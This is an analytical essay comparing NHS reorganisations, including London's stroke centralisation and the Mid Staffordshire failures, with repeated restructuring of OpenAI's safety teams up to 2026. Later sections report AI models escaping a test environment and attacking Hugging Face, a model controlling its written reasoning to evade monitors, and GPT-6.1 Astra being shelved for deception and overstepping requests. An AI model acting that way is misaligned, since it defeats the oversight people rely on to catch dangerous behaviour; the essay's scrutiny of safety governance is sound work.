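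Nothing in Haas's account suggests that the mothers or babies were harmed, so the episode would not appear in a study of deaths or injuries. She told the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, that "there's no measurement" and that the usual quality measures do not pick up the effects of hospitals joining together. Her examples make the danger believable, but we cannot learn from interviews how often it leads to injury.

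### The centralisation of stroke care

London's reorganisation of stroke services is the best evidence that reorganisation does not generally harm patients. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can sometimes dissolve the clot with a drug, but only within a few hours and after a scan has ruled out bleeding. Research before the reorganisation had shown that patients were more likely to survive in a ward with a specialist stroke team.

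Until 2010, ambulances in London took stroke patients to the nearest of 30 hospitals. Planners then chose eight to run "hyperacute" units with specialists and scanners available day and night. They used a model of travel times to place the units so that every Londoner would be within 30 minutes of one by ambulance. Patients spent up to three days in a hyperacute unit before going home or to a stroke unit, usually one close to where they lived.

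Greater Manchester reorganised that year too and had planned to do the same. But people there worried about moving patients long distances and getting them back, and some saw the specialist units only as places to give the clot-dissolving drug. Greater Manchester therefore sent patients to a specialist unit only if their symptoms had begun within the past four hours.

*Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas on mortality* (Morris, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare each city with the rest of urban England. *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison after Manchester opened its specialist units to all stroke patients in 2015. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty.

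| Change | Patients eligible for a specialist unit | Share treated in one | Deaths within 90 days, relative to elsewhere | Hospital stay, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2010 | All | 93% | 1.1 points lower (2.1 lower to 0.1 lower) | 1.4 days shorter |
| Greater Manchester, 2010 | Those within four hours of first symptoms | 39% | No significant change | 2.0 days shorter |
| Greater Manchester, 2015 | All | 86% | 1.3 points lower (2.7 lower to 0.01 higher) | 1.5 days shorter |

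In London the reduction was about 168 deaths over 21 months, with a plausible range of 19 to 316. Manchester's second attempt supports the London result. Planners there saw no fall in deaths when they restricted access to the specialist units, but when they removed the restriction, deaths appeared to fall by about as much as in London. The overall Manchester estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. The fall was clearer among patients at the specialist units, at about 69 deaths a year.

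The main weakness of both studies is that the hospital database did not record how severe each stroke was. If London's specialist units attracted milder cases from outside the city, its death rate would have fallen without better care. A separate national audit showed no obvious difference in severity between London and elsewhere, but it only began after the reorganisation.

Some Londoners may have received worse care. *Centralisation of acute stroke services in London* (Friebel, Hauck and Aylin, 2018) found that 15% of patients were still being treated in hospitals without a specialist unit two years later. In the hospitals that were supposed to stop treating acute strokes, six of seven measures got worse, including deaths within 7 and 30 days. Friebel and colleagues could not tell whether those patients were unusually ill or the hospitals had lost skills while winding down the service.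 The estimate of 168 fewer deaths covers patients across the whole city, so on balance Londoners still gained.

London's stroke death rate showed no significant variation between July 2010 and March 2016. In the middle of that period, the government abolished the bodies that commissioned and supervised the city's hospitals, so a good clinical arrangement can apparently survive administrative upheaval. But this part of the research compared London only with its own past. Stroke deaths were falling elsewhere in England, so even if London kept its lower death rate, its advantage over the rest of England may have shrunk.

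London's stroke reorganisation changed where ambulances took patients and which team treated them. Its planners had clinical evidence that this should help, and they could count how many patients reached the right unit. When ministers merge two commissioners, they change who signs a hospital's contracts and who reads its figures. Any benefit to stroke patients then depends on many other people's decisions, and ministers seldom name a clinical result that would show they had been wrong. The London evidence therefore supports reorganising a service when its planners know how patients will benefit, but not redrawing administrative boundaries in the hope that care will improve.

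The two kinds of reorganisation can overlap. A merger may give one board the authority to close a weak unit that a separate board would have defended. But London and Manchester agreed on specialist units across many hospitals without first merging them all into one organisation.

### Inquiries find disasters, and averages hide them

Inquiries such as the one into Mid Staffordshire's hospitals give a bleaker picture than the merger studies, partly because governments set them up to trace the causes of disasters. They never examine the hospitals whose commissioners merged without anything going wrong.

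The 2006 mergers roughly halved the number of primary care trusts, so most of the old trusts must have taken part. An inquiry into almost any hospital failure in the next few years would probably have found that the local commissioner had recently merged, even if the mergers did no harm. To learn whether they did, researchers would have to compare hospital failure rates in areas where commissioners had merged and areas where they had not.

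Inquiries can trace a warning from person to person and find where it stopped, which statistics cannot do. This is much better evidence than a failure merely happening around the same time as a reorganisation. It can establish that reorganisation contributed to a particular failure, but not how often reorganisation has that effect.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide serious harm at a few hospitals. Suppose that deaths had risen by a quarter at 5 of the 246 acquired American hospitals and stayed the same at the other 241. Each hospital had about 3,000 Medicare admissions a year, so the five would have had roughly 240 extra deaths a year between them. The average death rate across all 246 would have risen by only 0.03 percentage points, well within the study's margin of error. Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that average effects might obscure the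 harm or benefit of individual deals.

If reorganisation mainly weakens the people who watch for trouble, its harm should be concentrated at the few hospitals that are becoming dangerous, where problems then last longer than they should. Losing a good commissioner makes little difference at a hospital that is already safe. A study of average deaths is badly suited to detecting this pattern, so a finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence against it.

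The merger studies follow hospitals that merged or changed owners, whereas the inquiries were worried about reorganisations of commissioners, regional authorities and regulators. When ministers reorganise those bodies across England at once, as they did in 2013, researchers can only compare England with Scotland or Wales, whose health services differ in many other ways.

### What researchers know about repeated reorganisation

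There is almost no evidence on whether a third reorganisation harms patients more than a first. The effects of a single merger are easiest to measure when the years on either side are stable, so researchers tend to leave out places that had several mergers in succession.

*Hospital Mergers, Hospital Choice, and Care Quality for Pregnant Enrollees in Medicaid* (Desai, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 counties with exactly one merger and excluded another 30 because they had had several. The study used 527,499 hospital admissions for childbirth among women on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. After a merger in their county, women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to give birth in a hospital with intensive care for newborns. Severe tears in births without instruments rose by 0.4 percentage points from 1.9%, and deaths of mothers did not change.

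Norway has the opposite problem, because few of its hospitals remained untouched for comparison. More than 90% of its public hospitals went through at least one merger between 2000 and 2010, according to *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees*. Researchers could still compare hospitals that had merged once with those that had merged several times, but that study, like the Flemish research on repeated reform, was about staff absence.

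The timing of the single-merger results gives some reason for concern. In the fourth year after a merger, waiting times and deficits in England were at their worst, and American patients' ratings were still falling. If the effects take four years or more to develop, an organisation that reorganises every two or three years will begin each reorganisation before anyone can tell what the last one did. Nobody has measured whether it is more common for the effects to accumulate or for a later reorganisation to repair some of the earlier damage, as the CQC's return to specialist inspection teams was meant to do.

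## Who answers for safety at OpenAI after repeated reorganisations

Safety teams at an AI developer test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and build safeguards against them. They also look for misuse after release and research how to make models follow people's intentions.

OpenAI's safety teams have changed names, leaders and managers many times, while two bodies above them have stayed in place. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, that evaluates risks and advises the company's leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. As at Stafford, a risk could go unattended if a reorganisation left each group unsure what the others were doing.

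The evidence about OpenAI is thinner than the evidence about Stafford, and consists mostly of press reports, a leaked memo, remarks by former staff and the company's own statements. No public inquiry has traced a warning from person to person within OpenAI, as the Francis inquiry did in the NHS.

### The changes since 2023

Press reports usually name a team's leader but not the leader's manager, so the table gives a full reporting line only for July 2026.

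| Date | Change | Responsible before | Responsible after | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI replaces its trust and safety division | A division whose head had left in July | Three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness | Each team would handle a different kind of safety work |
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Other research teams | OpenAI was integrating the work across its research |
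| July 2024 | Preparedness changes leader | Aleksander Madry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Madry moved to work on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Miles Brundage | The chief economist for part of the work, other teams for the rest | Brundage announced the change as he left |
| By April 2025 | Preparedness loses its second leader | Candela | Sandhini Agarwal, through the Safety Advisory Group | Agarwal was already running the governance work |
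| Early 2026 | Preparedness gets a new leader | No named head | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI wanted someone to prepare for growing risks |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Joshua Achiam | Various teams | OpenAI confirmed that members had moved to other roles |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under research | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen | Faster training and releases had made safety harder to coordinate |
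| Late July 2026 (disputed) | Preparedness loses its third leader, and perhaps ceases to be a team | Scandinaro | Separate leads for each subject, who report to Jain | OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

The first row comes from *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among three teams instead. The Superalignment team was meant to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, then dissolved it almost as soon as its two leaders left. It is unclear whether the promise still applied to whoever took over the team's work.

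The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI broke up the team and gave part of its work to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going (Fortune, 2024).

Gizmodo took the Mission Alignment team to be Superalignment's successor. If it was, OpenAI dissolved both the original team and its replacement within 21 months. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), the company had said Mission Alignment's purpose was to keep its systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. OpenAI made Achiam its "chief futurist", and he left five months later.

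The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, has changed leaders most often. When Candela's departure as its leader became public in April 2025, a company spokesperson told the AI newsletter Obsolete that Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. The spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

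OpenAI then decided it wanted a head of preparedness after all, and in December 2025 it advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus shares (Fortune, 2025). The remit ranged from computer security to mental health (Ha, 2025). Scandinaro, who got the job, came from a safety role at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor (*OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*). He had left the post by mid-August, less than eight months after it was advertised.

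OpenAI ended or moved safety teams four times between May 2024 and July 2026, not counting changes of leader and the disputed case. These changes came about nine months apart on average, compared with 16 months at England's integrated care boards. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat worse than it was, because three of its four changes each ended a single team, while the cuts to the care boards affected every board.

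The July 2026 reorganisation affected every safety team. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo in which Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Glaese. Glaese, who was vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

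The memo made it clearer who was responsible by setting out a single line from Jain to Glaese to Chen. About five weeks later, OpenAI and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether one of the teams on that line still existed.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described this as "streamlining" before its planned stock market flotation. The report was more alarming because, weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

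Other outlets repeated the story, and OpenAI then denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

The outlets handled the denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) put the denial above the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, left that text unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

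The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different senior people lead on different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. The Financial Times places them in other teams, whereas OpenAI says they belong to Preparedness and share a manager. Both could be describing the same organisation chart. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know whether the staff who had worked for Scandinaro still worked together and whether they produced a single assessment of each model. OpenAI's statement covered neither point. Engadget's original text also mentions staff cuts, but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

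Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". If OpenAI's account is right, Jain should hold it, since all the subject leads report to her. But she also had the rest of the safety organisation to run, and in July her appointment was interim. By August the company was calling her its head of safety, though it is unclear whether the job had become permanent. According to Constantin, OpenAI first named the executive supervising this work when it replied to the press.

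### Who assesses, advises and decides

OpenAI's published rules for this work should make clear who does what even when the teams change. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before releasing a model, staff test it and compile a report on its capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

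| Task | Who does it under the April 2025 framework | What outsiders could not tell in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and report the results | "Our team", not otherwise identified | Whether one team still covered every subject |
| Advise | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint for one-year terms | Who chaired the group |
| Decide | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Whether the chief executive had delegated the decision |
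| Oversee | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews decisions, and the board, which can reverse them | Whether the committee had examined the reorganisation |

It is unclear who chairs the group now. Agarwal, who was leading it in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The role is meant to rotate under the framework, so she may have handed it over before she left.

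The gap in the first row is more serious. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, established a dedicated Preparedness team. The 2025 version gives no task to a team of that name. OpenAI could therefore disband the team without breaking its published rules, and outsiders cannot tell from those rules whether it has. Leaving out team names makes sense, because the document would otherwise go out of date at every reorganisation, but OpenAI could have assigned the testing to a named post, as it assigned the final decision to the chief executive.

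OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It lists a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems among those who may propose changes to it. Within three months, Scandinaro had left the preparedness post and an interim appointee had taken over the safety systems post. The section on responsibility for managing risk names two legal entities, one for the United States and one for the European Union, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. A regulator who follows that reference will find the advisory group and the chief executive, but not the person in charge of testing. OpenAI also promises to publish material updates to the document within 30 days, but that promise covers changes to the text, so the company could reorganise its teams without having to publish an update.

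Dividing the work by subject also makes it unclear who leads on risks outside the named subjects. The three subjects that OpenAI named in August match the framework's three "tracked" categories of risk. The framework also has five "research" categories, including a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, to underperform deliberately in tests and to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI did not say in its statement who led on those. Other staff, perhaps in Glaese's alignment teams, may well have been responsible for them.

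Some risks belong to more than one category. According to the framework, a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone could evade OpenAI's monitoring and so weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. The attack on Hugging Face also spanned categories, since the models both escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A cybersecurity lead and an alignment researcher might each reasonably expect the other to take charge. Parsons, the former primary care trust chief, described the same assumption among Stafford's commissioners. Nobody has shown that this assumption caused OpenAI to miss a danger.

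One anonymous former employee's recollection offers a little evidence of confusion inside OpenAI. The person told Obsolete that, even while working there, they found it hard to tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. The account dates from April 2025 or earlier, so the 2026 reorganisation cannot have caused the confusion it describes.

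### What happened after August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before.

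A month after the supposed disbanding, people at OpenAI were still testing for catastrophic risks, and their results led the company to put its own product, Astra, in its strictest category. This is the best evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the dispute. But separate teams could have produced the same result as a single team. Astra's rating also concerned only cybersecurity, which had someone clearly in charge, so it does little to show whether anyone was watching for risks that span several subjects.

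The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, later appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an alignment researcher who has long taken the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and the Foundation wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so this could strengthen oversight. But under the 2025 framework, the committee gets its information from OpenAI's leaders, and his appointment does not settle who below them assembles it. A critic quoted by O'Brien (2025) already thought that the commitments behind the committee's powers might prove to be just "words on paper".

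### Whether safety belongs inside research

Chen said OpenAI reorganised in July because it was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The strongest argument for having safety staff work alongside researchers is timing. A separate team that receives a finished model shortly before launch can ask for a delay or extra filters, but it cannot easily change what the model has learned. Someone working with the researchers can spot a problem in an early version, when it is easier to fix. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a check immediately before release would have come too late to prevent it. The framework's rules for Critical models also apply during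 development, and safety staff can hardly enforce them if they are not involved at that stage.

The CQC's experience lends some support to the view that expertise is more useful close to the work it concerns. In 2023 the regulator moved its chief inspectors into a directorate that did not manage inspections, and two years later it was putting specialist leaders back in charge.

The case against the July change is that it makes safety less independent. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, points out that safety now reports to Glaese and, through her, to the chief research officer. If Jain wants to delay a model, the first two people she has to persuade are responsible for producing it. Even when acting in good faith, a manager in charge of both research and safety will settle many disagreements between them privately, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board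 may never hear about them. MPs heard a similar objection to moving HSSIB's investigators into the CQC, which those investigators sometimes have to examine.

OpenAI has accepted that safety governance should be independent at board level. After its Safety and Security Committee completed an initial 90-day review, OpenAI published five sets of recommendations that it had adopted from the committee, the first of which called for independent governance of safety and security. The July change did not break that commitment, because it left the committee in place, but it removed some of the separation at lower levels of the company.

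The safety teams had less independence to lose than critics sometimes imply. The 2025 framework gave them no veto. Under it, OpenAI's leaders choose the advisory group's members and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". If Stan's count is right, safety had also reported to a research lead before. But staff who cannot block a launch have to rely on persuasion, so it matters more that someone outside research hears their objections.

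The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. People who build safeguards benefit from working closely with researchers, while people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough need some distance from them. OpenAI has formally kept the judging separate by assigning it to the Safety Advisory Group. But the group relies on reports about each model's capabilities and safeguards, and the staff who appear to write those reports have worked for the head of research since July.

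## Whether safety reviews and staff morale have suffered at AI developers

OpenAI's safety staff have to keep testing models while the company changes whom they report to. If reorganisation stalls their work, as it stalled new services at the merged London trusts, the likely signs are important posts left empty, late or rushed tests, and safety reports that come out after the models they describe. If it wears people down, experienced staff are likely to leave or stop raising problems. Several of these signs have appeared at OpenAI, but a company under competitive pressure might show most of them even if it never reorganised.

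### Empty posts and faster releases

Empty posts are the easiest of these signs to connect with reorganisation. OpenAI's Preparedness team had no named head for about ten months, from April 2025, when Candela's departure became public, until Dylan Scandinaro arrived in February 2026. Constantin reports that Scandinaro held the post for around five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI. He stayed at OpenAI, so any successor could still ask him which risks were unresolved.

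Testing continued while OpenAI had no head of preparedness. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company set out how it was expanding tests and strengthening safeguards. This is OpenAI's description of its own work, but it suggests that staff could apply the Preparedness Framework for a while without anyone in that post.

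The Next Web reported that after the July 2026 reorganisation, Saachi Jain ran safety systems at OpenAI as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. An interim head may put off long projects that a successor could cancel, but the post was never vacant.

The evidence on speed points more clearly to competition. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 model updates at OpenAI in the year to February 2026, or at least one every 18 days on average. Mark Chen told staff in a July memo, quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, that "release cycles have come down greatly". He was explaining why OpenAI needed to reorganise, so the faster releases came before the reorganisation and can't be a result of it. A count of releases also doesn't show how long staff spent on each review, because some updates are minor and OpenAI may have hired more testers or automated more of the tests.

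### How OpenAI reviewed Astra

The best test of whether reviews stalled is what OpenAI did in the weeks after it reportedly broke up the Preparedness team.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI breaks up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and announces this the next day |
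| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run after bringing in new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra and publishes its safety report |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI was willing to slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Then, in August, it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections.

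The tests were substantive. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that it might have seen the answers during training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. They labelled the new test June to August 2026, which suggests that someone was still working on it after the supposed break-up.

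OpenAI also published unflattering results about Astra on the day it released the model. The company's monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control that reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Safety staff who were afraid of their managers might have softened or buried such a finding, which is the danger Kleizen's research raises for agencies that governments keep reforming.

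All of this is OpenAI's own account, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers can also take a Critical rating as a sign of how capable a model is, so the rating was partly in OpenAI's interest. The release came only two days after the rating, although work on safeguards had begun weeks earlier. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that restricting Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses in computer systems.

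The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but Jain said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been releasing models rapidly all month. It had launched two more GPT-6 models only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

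Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra "our most aligned model to date". Its successor then failed the company's tests, so reviewers evidently cannot assume that good results for one version will hold for the next. Each release needs a substantial new review, and a faster schedule adds to the work even if no team is reorganised.

When the dispute over Preparedness began, Constantin proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. The clearest case since then is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported before OpenAI confirmed it later that day.

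The August pause and the September cancellation are strong evidence that OpenAI could still review a model and stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the reorganisation did no damage, because reviews of nearly finished models are the work a company is least likely to neglect. At the merged London trusts, doctors went on treating patients while planned improvements to services fell 18 months behind. The equivalent at OpenAI would be delays to longer-term work, such as designing tests for abilities that no model has yet or rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and these might not become apparent for a year.

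OpenAI's best-known failure in long-term safety work was caused by a shortage of computing power rather than by restructuring. The company had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but the New Yorker found that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after resigning that it had been "struggling for compute", in a thread quoted by Lawfare. The shortage held up the research before OpenAI dissolved the team, so the dissolution cannot have caused the failure.

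### What outside assessors can find out

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" and examine how it evaluates and manages risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Setting up a new kind of outside check within about two months suggests that safety work had not stalled. Other researchers complained that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

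Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the staff messaging system. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted its assessors, they would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

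OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

Access to staff matters because much of the NHS evidence on delay and morale came from conversations. Fulop's team learned how far services had slipped by interviewing people inside and outside the London trusts, and inspectors told Dash and Richards what had gone wrong at the CQC. An assessor can see from a model's test results whether OpenAI completed a review, but will find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer had enough time or has given up arguing with a manager. An employee who wants to tell the assessor this in confidence will also hesitate if the company has to know about the conversation.

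### Why safety staff have left

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He also led the safety reports for 12 launches, which makes him unusually well placed to judge the reviews. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hardworking, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary.

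Robinson objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". The failures grow as the models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

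Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken. In the passages news outlets quoted, he complained about speed and culture but did not mention teams being moved. His essay is therefore good evidence that an experienced insider thought OpenAI was reviewing models too hastily, but weak evidence that reorganisation was the reason. He resigned less than a week after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so he was not reassured by a review that had stopped a launch.

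Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, had reported no connection between it and the dismissals. The dismissals could affect morale, though they are not evidence of change fatigue. Colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did may become more careful about what they tell anyone. Kleizen's Norwegian surveys measured that kind of fearful silence, which can arise without any reorganisation.

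Other people who worked on safety or policy at OpenAI have given a variety of reasons for leaving.

| Who left | When | Main reason given | Did they blame a reorganisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Disagreement with leaders about the company's priorities | No; his team ended after he resigned |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | He could be more effective outside the company | No; his team ended as he left |
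| Rosie Campbell | After Brundage | The end of the AGI Readiness team, and his departure | Yes, in part |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI's plans for advertising | No |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Too little care between launches | Not in the passages quoted in the press |

Campbell's statement most clearly links a departure to reorganisation. She had worked with Brundage on AI governance, and PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she named the dissolution of the team as a specific factor in her decision to leave. The effect of the reorganisation is still hard to isolate, because OpenAI broke up the team when its leader resigned. Campbell lost her team and a close colleague at the same time, and might have left over either.

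Departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team caused its reorganisation. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolved the team only after he and Sutskever had left. Anyone who counted resignations around that date would find a cluster and could easily mistake it for an effect of the reorganisation.

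Hitzig's departure shows that the timing of a resignation can be misleading about its cause. She resigned in the same week that news broke of the end of the Mission Alignment team, but CNN (2026) reports that she objected to OpenAI's emerging advertising strategy and warned that the company could use what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs to manipulate them.

Some direct evidence suggests that the reorganisations themselves bothered staff. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff, according to Constantin. The same week, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". Neither account gives the number of frustrated staff, which could be a handful or most of the safety organisation. CTech reported that OpenAI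 has defended the changes as integrating safety more deeply into development, and some staff may well agree.

### How many have left

The closest thing to retention data is a count by one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Losing nearly half of a specialist group within a year would damage institutional memory in any organisation.

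Kokotajlo's phrase sounds like the withdrawal McMillan found among nurses, but he was describing people who resigned, whereas her nurses stayed and went quiet. OpenAI had dissolved only one major safety team by then, and Fortune linked the departures to the company's shift towards products. The count is also rough, because Kokotajlo had already left when he gave it and who counts as working on AGI safety is partly a matter of judgement.

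People have been leaving other parts of OpenAI too. By August 2026, Business Insider had counted 12 executives who had left that year, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, while Axios itself attributed them mainly to strategy. If sales and safety chiefs are leaving in the same month, the cause may be the approaching flotation and changes at the top of the company rather than something specific to the safety teams.

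OpenAI's rivals have lost staff as well. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports that safety researchers left Anthropic in February 2026, the same week Hitzig left OpenAI. The newsletter Memorandum estimated that about half of the founding team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left within a year, though founders are not necessarily safety staff. Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers in 2025. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. If researchers had turnover figures for Google's safety staff before and after, they could use them to test the effects of a single large merger.

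Researchers could separate the effect of reorganisation from these other causes by comparing resignations in reorganised and untouched teams before and after each change, as the hospital merger studies did with deaths. Small teams would make this much harder. Mission Alignment had seven members, so one resignation for a better offer would raise its departure rate by 14 percentage points.

### How far the NHS comparison holds

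The loss of organisational memory should carry over to AI developers more readily than the other effects. In a team of seven, one person may be the only one who understands a particular test or remembers why colleagues distrusted a result. If she leaves for a competitor, her old employer may find it awkward to call her with questions. A team that small does have less to hand over than the merging commissioners around Stafford, who had to transfer responsibility for dozens of services. Its members can describe their unfinished work to new managers in an afternoon, if someone asks them to.

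Growth reduces the share of staff who remember a company's earlier problems, which does not happen in the shrinking NHS bureaucracy. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Growth alone could explain that. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody resigns, only about 9% of its employees will have been there for three and a half years. The other 91% know about problems from before they joined only if someone has told them or left a written record. Reorganisation then worsens a weakness that the company would have anyway.

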